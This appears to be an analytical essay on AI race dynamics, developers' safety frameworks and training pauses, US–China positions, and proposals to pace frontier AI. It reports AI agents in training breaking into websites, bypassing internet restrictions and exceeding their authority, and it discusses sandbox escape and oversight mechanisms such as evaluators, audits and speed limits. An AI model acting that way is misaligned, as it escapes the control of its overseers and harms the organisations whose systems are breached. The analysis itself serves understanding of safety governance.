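Anthropic says it made the change in response to a collective action problem. It argues that the total danger depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. In assurance game terms, the company weakened its promise because it thought its rivals were likely to continue.

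GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability level could trigger very burdensome precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is a good argument, but it also applies to the new policy. A company that must delay when it has both a highly capable model and a significant lead has an incentive to conclude that it lacks one of them.

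Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause about rivals to its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

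OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to changes at the frontier. The logic seems to be that a second dangerous system adds little danger once the first is available. This is plausible for misuse, because a criminal will choose whichever system has the weakest safeguards. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because a second system that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger from the first.

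Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. If several companies adopted one like it, a single careless release could lower standards at all of them, even if each stayed somewhat safer than the company that made the release. The requirement to announce any adjustment guards against this, since employees and journalists would notice. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the 2025 version, describes the framework as a weak commitment in general and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to capabilities at the "Critical" level, its highest.

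In 2026 OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But that August the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

### Shorter tests and late reports

Some of the evidence on corner-cutting is much stronger than the rest because outsiders can check the date on a safety report but not how long a company spent testing.

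In spring 2025 Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and the first version of the report, in April, had few details. OpenAI's new framework that month made it voluntary to test whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. According to Fortune, the company had previously required these tests.

Anthropic relaxed its "ASL-3" security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The change, made on 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the launch caused the change.

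In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for finding out what a model can do. These lapses are among the best documented because Anthropic reported them itself, and a company that disclosed less might look better.

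The evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing is weaker. The Decoder mentions 2025 reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. These reports relied largely on unnamed insiders, who may well have been right, but outsiders can't check their accounts.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed some of their training more than once.

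The first pauses followed a series of incidents. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test did things their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden, including breaking into websites, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The two-week pause applied to training aimed at deployment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. Altman had acknowledged that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reports.

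Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had also paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside tests of the models' hacking abilities. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed when Anthropic announced the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the training pause to two incidents reported in late July.

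Anthropic's earlier response is hard to reconcile with this disclosure. The delay in announcing the pause also matters because, in an assurance game, a pause reassures rivals only if they know about it. In mid-August, OpenAI may have thought it was the only company holding back.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped that training run. Within days it also paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming, but it would first have to be confident that it had added enough safeguards.

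Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority during tests. A company that cared only about staying ahead might have released it anyway, although customers would have had reason to complain.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He wrote that the delay of at least six weeks wasn't due to any incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal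 use of one. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait at least 14 days before using it for research on future models.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in what he described as a race. But a six-week pause in pretraining doesn't necessarily delay the finished model by six weeks, because other work can continue. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic had also released new models in the preceding months, including updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable.

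Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, which is a better sign of what it is giving up, because those people can't improve the next model's capabilities at the same time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that they include senior technical leaders, and that dozens had already moved, mostly from teams that train and run models.

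However, some of this work would also appeal to a company that cared only about winning. Anthropic is using the delay partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and plans to protect its research secrets similarly. Better security would keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would also stop competitors from copying Anthropic's work.

### The missing comparison

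The pauses are good evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which competitors who are nearly tied abandon caution. Like Meta's delay of Muse, they also suggest that companies have some choice about how fast they move, but they don't show that competition has little effect on safety.

Most of the pauses followed incidents involving the company's own agents. A company whose agents have broken into other organisations' systems needs to find out what went wrong, whether or not it has rivals. In September Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. A pause by a company that had suffered no incident would have been better evidence of restraint, so Anthropic's November delay is the most informative case, although the company had its own incidents in the summer.

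Nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without competitors. Suppose a company pauses for two weeks. Without rivals, it might have paused for three months, for the same two weeks, or not at all if its customers had nowhere else to go. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the pause alone whether competition shortened it, had no effect on it, or caused it. The same problem applies to safety spending, which may also rise each year simply because the companies' models become more dangerous.

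The closest thing to a comparison between weaker and stronger competition is OpenAI's own history. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for almost a year after its release. OpenAI's lead has since shrunk to weeks, and if the reports are right, it has tested later models for less time, as the race models predict. But OpenAI now releases models much more often, many of them modest improvements, and it has automated more of its testing. Either change could have shortened the reviews without any pressure from rivals.

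Companies' explanations of their decisions can also show the effects of competition. Anthropic names its competitors' expected behaviour as the reason for dropping its unconditional pledge, which is direct evidence that competition changed at least one promise. Blaming rivals is convenient, but admitting to a weakened safety commitment also damages a company with Anthropic's reputation. Competition seems to have limited embedded evaluators' access too. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, haven't given them the full employee-like access the companies promised.

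Rivals' reactions to a pause are harder to interpret. Anthropic and Meta released new models in the months after OpenAI's September pause, but this may not mean that they saw an opportunity to get ahead, since a company releasing a model in October would have done most of the training earlier. Their decisions about new training runs would be better evidence, but companies seldom announce those.

Anthropic's decision in January could provide better evidence. If a competitor releases a much stronger model before then and Anthropic still extends its delay, it will have accepted a visible competitive loss. If it resumes on time, it may have met its safety goals or lost patience. Outsiders could tell which only if Anthropic had set out those goals in enough detail beforehand, or if an embedded evaluator could report on whether it had met them.

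## Why do some leaders reject coordination but accept competition?

Anthropic can extend its own delay without anyone's permission, but a limit on every frontier developer would require government action. American leaders have refused such a limit while welcoming competition with China. Chinese officials call for cooperation, but they didn't offer to slow down either in their replies to Amodei.

### What American leaders have refused

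Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made the broadest refusal on 24 September 2025, a year before Amodei called for pacing. He told the UN Security Council that the administration totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* and Axios (2025) give the same wording. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi the following February, saying AI could not lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control".

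Kratsios rejected oversight by international bodies, which is narrower than rejecting every agreement. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the US wanted countries to keep control of their own AI policies and preferred to work with like-minded nations. Trump used stronger language at the UN on 22 September 2026, rejecting "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Yet Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that his government was discussing an AI communication channel with China that week.

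Trump objects to slowing down mainly because of China. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, reporters asked Trump whether the industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace. He replied that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Anews, *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*, 2026). He accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

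US House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites Axios for this and adds that Johnson did see a need for some guardrails. Two days later he said that America couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters for those remarks.

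Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, fears losing the AI race more openly than anyone else in the administration. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* interprets this as including America's large defence budget.

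When CBS News asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang about a slowdown and its effect on competition with China, he said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* also reports his caveat that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe or unfinished product. Taken literally, his answer means he would want the same speed even if every Chinese developer shut down, so he isn't describing a race. A verified pause by China would remove much of Trump's and Johnson's stated objection to slowing down, but it wouldn't address Huang's.

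### What Beijing wants instead

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded to the American debate by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance. He said everyone should promote open and inclusive development of AI. Five days earlier his colleague Mao Ning had said that China and the United States, as AI powers, should cooperate more, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Mỹ 'sẽ không còn tương lai' nếu thua Trung Quốc*. President Xi Jinping said in July that no single country should dominate AI.

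China has also backed institutions that the United States has avoided. At the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese representative Jia Guide presented China as a pioneer in helping other countries build their AI capacity. A year earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested basing it in Shanghai.

This does differ from Washington's approach, but mainly in how it treats access to AI and its benefits. A country can share models, train foreign engineers and support a new international organisation while its own companies develop as fast as they can. When the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI in September 2026, neither China nor the United States signed.

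Chinese commentators have been blunter than the diplomats about Amodei's proposal. *Global Times*, a newspaper that the Chinese Communist Party controls, quoted several experts who argue that the American calls to slow down and the American refusals to do so are both meant to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that no company will really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

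Ma's prediction does not account for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but what Amodei wrote gives some basis for the charge of containment. He urged tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He also said that democracies should slow down only as much as they can without losing their lead, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request that China accept second place.

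### "The danger is exaggerated"

Trump says that "a lot of negative forces" are raising problems that will never happen. At the UN he compared them to people who, he claimed, had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Huang made a more careful argument on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế* reports that he distinguished technical faults, which engineers can trace and fix, from forecasts of doom, whose probabilities he considers unscientific. He also listed alarming predictions that hadn't come true on schedule, including one that AI would replace radiologists.

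A leader may also reject coordination because they believe the shared hazard is negligible. In the earlier example, two developers have no wish to win and a fear of losing worth 6. If the hazard falls to zero, a developer whose rival continues gets −6 by pausing and −3 by continuing. If the rival pauses, the developer gets 0 either way. Pausing therefore never helps, so a leader who believes the hazard is negligible can reject a pause without distrusting China.

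The failed predictions count in Huang's favour, and nobody can calculate the chance of an unprecedented disaster from past cases, but that limit applies to his own estimate too. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, weeks after he had advised labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control. His estimate also leaves out the years after 2030, which make up most of the period that worries people.

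Huang's method of finding faults and fixing them works as long as people can still fix the first serious fault. They could in the incidents of 2026, although agents broke into other organisations' systems before their developers stopped them. They might not be able to if a system resisted correction. Huang is closer to Amodei than his slogan suggests, at least on testing, because he wants independent checks similar to financial audits.

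Huang also has a commercial reason to play down the danger, because he sells the chips. Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, reports that Huang suggested the companies' alarm about AI-driven hacking is also a sales pitch. His own reassurances are open to the same suspicion. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that Trump phoned Huang during the Los Angeles event and attacked the calls for a slowdown over the loudspeaker, and that Huang told the president he was right.

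### "China would cheat"

Some leaders would accept restraint in principle but expect the other side to break its word. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down.

The more a country fears losing, the less doubt it can tolerate about whether its rival will pause. In the two-developer example, a developer with no wish to win continues if it thinks the chance of its rival continuing is above 4/*l*, where *l* is its loss from coming second. That threshold is two thirds if the loss is 6, but only 10 percent if the loss is 40. Someone who shares Bessent's view that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory will therefore refuse to pause even if China is very likely to keep its promise.

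American officials point to distillation as evidence of bad faith. On 8 September the FBI and two other agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or small units of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government may have known. A week later, Bessent told Congress that distillation is "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*. China called the accusations baseless.

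If the accusations are true, they show that Chinese companies will get around restrictions that their American competitors impose. They don't show that Beijing would break an agreement it had signed, since no agreement on distillation existed. But they suggest that an agreement would need strong verification. So do the simulated races of Intelligence Rising, in which at least one major party usually chose to cheat.

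The accusations also weaken the case against slowing down. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026), a scholar of international relations argues that slowing American development would slow China's too. Distillation is one way this could happen, because a company that learns from American models would have less to learn if those models improved more slowly. Beijing's denial supports the case against slowing down. Mao said that China's progress comes from its own technological strength, and if so, Chinese developers could continue at full speed while the Americans waited.

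### "An agreement would fix the present ranking"

Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that AI governance shouldn't become a way to lock in existing advantages or constrain other countries. This objection would apply even if both sides fully kept to a pause, because the country that was ahead when the pause began would still be ahead when it ended.

Judging by the models of self-interested restraint, China seems to have reason to worry. In the main example from Roussel and colleagues, the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states pause, and the laggard does better by racing. Stafford and Trager's bargain works only if the laggard accepts that its rival will build transformative AI first. Attempts to control nuclear weapons met the same difficulty. Rendall and colleagues compare some AI proposals to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would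 have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place.

American opponents of a pause have the opposite fear, that it would let China catch up. Both fears can be reasonable, but they concern different agreements. The gap stays roughly the same if both countries stop at the same time, but it closes if only the leader stops or if Chinese companies keep copying American methods during the pause. Negotiators would have to decide what should happen to the gap and then persuade one side to accept that decision.

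A small gap should make coordination easier, because a country that is only slightly behind gives up little by agreeing to stay there. But a country that expects to take the lead soon would lose that chance. Ma argues that US companies called for a slowdown because Chinese models were improving so fast that the companies expected China to take the lead soon.

### "Regulation would serve the largest companies"

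On 15 September Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation." Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the laws meant to control them for their own benefit. Li Yong, a Chinese trade researcher, voiced a similar suspicion to Qi, saying that warnings about runaway AI are a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead.

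The argument is about who profits from a rule, and it can be true even if the danger is real. Suppose a safety audit costs $50 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up with $20 million could not pay it. The start-up would have to close or sell itself, and the large company would have one fewer competitor.

Lawmakers could avoid this problem by applying the rule only to developers that train frontier models, which would exempt the start-up. The largest companies would then bear the costs. They might still benefit if the rule kept newcomers away from the frontier, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer competitors could also reduce the risk of disaster. The chance that a rule would help incumbents is a good reason to check its details, but it doesn't justify rejecting every rule.

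Bessent's alternative is more American open-source AI. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he presented this to Congress as an answer to Chinese competition. It would reduce the power of the big laboratories, but it fits badly with his wish to stay ahead, because Chinese developers could use any good American model to improve their own. Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ* reports Huang's observation in Los Angeles that open-source models blur national boundaries, because developers anywhere can download and adapt them.

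### "Leadership is the protection"

Trump said on 13 September that winning the AI race would help to address the risks of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Bessent told Congress that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Their argument depends on high enmity towards China, as the race models define enmity.

*Racing to the precipice* offers some support for this view, because a bigger capability gap lets the leader take more precautions and still win. In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues examine, Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of that lead for extra safety work when the danger was greatest.

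A lead gives time for caution only if the leader is willing to let it shrink. Trump wants to keep America's advantage, and Johnson rejects a moratorium because it would give that advantage up. If they hold to this, a longer lead wouldn't lead to more caution. Rendall and his co-authors add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, that China wouldn't attack to prevent an American victory, and that the United States could subdue China without unacceptable losses. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States.

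Winning also protects against only some of the dangers. It could stop China from using superintelligence to dominate America, but it wouldn't make an American system obey its developers. Leaders who say that AI could make the defence budget irrelevant can't also assume that such a powerful technology will be easy to control. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that officials who regard defeat as unacceptable could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The warning compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red".

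### Are both countries running the same race?

The United States and China compete in at least four ways, and the consequences of coming second differ greatly among them, but American leaders who refuse to coordinate assume that both countries are trying to win the same contest.

| Contest | Cost of coming second | Signs of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Possibly lasting subordination, if the first builder gains a decisive advantage | American officials speak of total victory; some Chinese companies say they want AGI |
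| Applications | Slower growth and lost customers | Both countries want AI throughout their economies |
| Chips | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Washington restricts some sales and permits others |
| Exports of models | Less revenue and influence abroad | Chinese companies offer cheap, downloadable models |

Huang thinks the result depends partly on how well a country gets AI into its companies, schools, laboratories and factories. This is the contest in the table's second row. Bessent's warning that there would be no day after tomorrow makes sense only for the contest in the first row. Cheap Chinese models could take customers from American companies without giving the Chinese government the power to dictate to the US government.

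Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence yet. They do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, or any obvious sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to get there first. They quote Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's conclusion in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of those actors probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Like Transformer, they trace much of the lobbying to the technology industry.

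A well-hidden project could look the same from outside, so the lower level of visible secrecy is fairly weak evidence. Open releases are better evidence, because a company that expected its best model to lead to world domination would be unlikely to let foreigners download it. But giving models away is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, and it could stop once it caught up.

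The strongest evidence on the other side is how capable Chinese models already are. The 2026 Stanford AI Index put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and Qi reports that models from the two countries have traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. JPMorgan analysts judged that two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, were close to the American frontier while costing much less to run.

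This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail by seven months on average. Both can be right, because Epoch's measure compares dates and the other compares scores. Small differences in score can also correspond to larger ones in reliability. A model that gets 97 percent of a test's questions right makes half as many mistakes as one that gets 94 percent. Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released, so the real gap could be larger.

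Chinese companies also spend heavily. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. That is far more than a company needs to adapt other people's models, but less than the $80 billion or so that Microsoft had said a month earlier it expected to spend on AI data centres in a single financial year. Alibaba could be spending this much to pursue superintelligence or only to rent out computers.

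China's capability and spending therefore show that it is a serious competitor, but they are weak evidence of its government's aims. The better evidence is still that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. However, a government can change its aims much faster than it can build data centres. If Beijing decided next year to race for superintelligence, it would start with companies only months behind the frontier. An American planner can accept that China isn't racing now and still worry that it might start.

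The American government isn't consistently racing to superintelligence either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Yet the government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This helps America compete in chips, but it also helps China train better models. A government that believed the loser of the race to superintelligence would have no future should find such sales very hard to justify.

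### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have overestimated rivals before and continued their own programmes after discovering the mistake. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early American programme, but by 1942 German leaders had decided against a full-scale attempt to build one. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because he thought it had lost its purpose. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

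John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed missile gap, the claim that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that this was wrong, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

In both cases the programme had acquired other supporters and purposes by the time the original fear proved unfounded. The war with Japan was still going on in 1945, and the air force wanted its missiles however many the Soviet Union had. American AI companies would still have customers and investors if Washington concluded that China had no interest in superintelligence. Correcting a mistaken belief about a rival might therefore remove an argument for speed without slowing anyone down much.

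The comparison is weaker on secrecy. German laboratories and Soviet launch sites were secret, whereas anybody can test a Chinese model on the day of its release. Americans today are more likely to be wrong about China's intentions, which they cannot observe directly, than about its capabilities. A mistaken race to superintelligence could also end in a disaster that neither side chose.

Intelligence agencies have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival's progress. In the summer of 1949, American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in 1953, but it tested one in August 1949.

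## What must a coordination proposal do if nobody admits to racing?

Governments have overestimated some rivals and underestimated others, so an agreement to slow AI development should hold up even if each side misjudges the other's aims. It should also hold up if neither side admits to racing, just as a speed limit works without drivers explaining why they are in a hurry. The agreement could regulate what companies do, whatever their motives. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other faces limits too. Shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

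### What each game requires

Suppose two developers have no wish to win but fear losing, as in the earlier assurance game. Each will pause if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to continue. A proposal then needs only to reassure each developer, and credible reports that its rival has stopped would be enough.

In the prisoner's dilemma version, reassurance doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival has paused still gains 2 by continuing. The proposal has to penalize continuing. An expected penalty of more than 2 turns the contest into an assurance game, and one of more than 3 makes pausing the best response even to a rival that continues. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine must exceed 8 to create an assurance game and 12 to make pausing the best response whatever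 the rival does.

Sometimes only the laggard would break a pause. In the main example from Roussel and colleagues, the laggard expects a payoff of about 0.15 from racing against a paused leader and 0.12 from pausing too. A benefit worth 0.04, given only if it pauses, would make pausing the better choice. The leader could provide this and still be much better off, since its expected payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.88 when the laggard pauses. The hard part is convincing the laggard that the benefit will continue.

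Negotiators can't tell from denials which of these games the rivals are playing, so they should combine monitoring, penalties and some benefit for the country that is behind. The 2026 proposals include a good deal of monitoring, fewer penalties and very little benefit for that country.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the letter. They say it rests on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that the ability to slow down is a good protection.

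The signers asked for a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use it yet. A company can support that without slowing down, which may explain why support came so easily. The request still addresses a real obstacle, because companies that would slow down alongside others need some way to check on one another.

The letter is not binding. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, has since turned the idea into recommendations that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to draft guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures.

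### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei called for slower AI progress and proposed three steps towards it. The first is for every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since done, though with less access than they promised. This step doesn't slow anyone down, but it could change what each company believes about the others, provided the evaluators publish their findings.

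The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* describes the checkpoints Amodei has in mind. If a model could break out of most sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test AI, its developer could go further only after showing that the model had almost no tendency to escape or to seize large numbers of computers. 凤凰网's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026) reports that he also raised possible limits on computing power for training and on how fast companies use AI to do AI research.

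Under such limits, a company that slowed down would no longer lose ground to its domestic rivals. But the limits might be illegal, because competitors that agree to delay better products can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver.

Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on research pace and safety standards from agreements on prices or output. American guidance already allows some joint ventures and standard-setting between competitors to be judged case by case, by weighing harms against benefits. Slower research might leave more computing power for customers, though they would wait longer for better models. Gan doesn't claim that this makes an exemption harmless. A law that set the pace would avoid much of the problem, because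 companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private bargain.

The third step is an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei sets out four levels, each more ambitious than the last:

1. A ban on AI help with biological weapons.
2. Tests of powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. A worldwide slowdown or pause.

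Countries have more to gain by cheating on higher-level agreements. Neither country gets ahead by helping somebody make a virus, so both would give up almost nothing by banning such help. A speed limit, however, would restrict what they are competing over. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei considers a full pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify. By the end of November, the progress he cited on the third step was an incident hotline with China and some encouragement of further cooperation.

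### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles for a possible American law, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent experts would test the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The fifth principle is the speed limit, under which developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.

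Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The comparison makes sense if each model speeds up the development of the next. Suppose a company takes 90 days to develop one model, 45 days to develop the next with that model's help, then 22.5 days, and so on (the numbers are invented). The table shows when the company would finish each model if it did no work on the next one during the wait.

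| Wait after each model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 135 | Day 158 | Day 169 |
| 14 days | Day 149 | Day 186 | Day 211 |
| 60 days | Day 195 | Day 278 | Day 349 |
| 90 days | Day 225 | Day 338 | Day 439 |

Without a wait, the company would finish an unlimited number of models by day 180. With a 60-day wait, it could never finish more than about six a year, however fast the research became. A fixed wait therefore greatly slows runaway progress but barely affects slow progress. The 14-day row matches Anthropic's voluntary wait, which exempts safety work.

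The table overstates the delay, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. A wait also doesn't limit how much more capable each new model is than the last. And lawmakers would have to define which models count, or a company could present a large advance as a series of minor updates.

A moderate rule that binds every company may achieve more than extreme voluntary restraint by one. In Gan's model, which uses illustrative figures, a common rule that delays everybody by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, while one company that slows down drastically lowers it only to 57 percent.

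In December 2026 the five principles were still an outline for legislation. Mowshowitz supports much of it but doubts that the required risk reports would be hard to game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept its scaling policy as the real one. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

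### What companies and governments have agreed

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan describes four layers of control that each company should set up: monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though it states that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later.

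The accord also leaves each company free to choose its own speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. If audits made safety research more productive, companies would respond by racing faster, which would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk. Gan's model doesn't measure the quality of oversight, though, and an auditor who noticed an AI escaping its sandbox could prevent a disaster without changing anyone's incentives. But the companies don't have to publish their audit results, so the accord gives a rival little reason to revise its beliefs.

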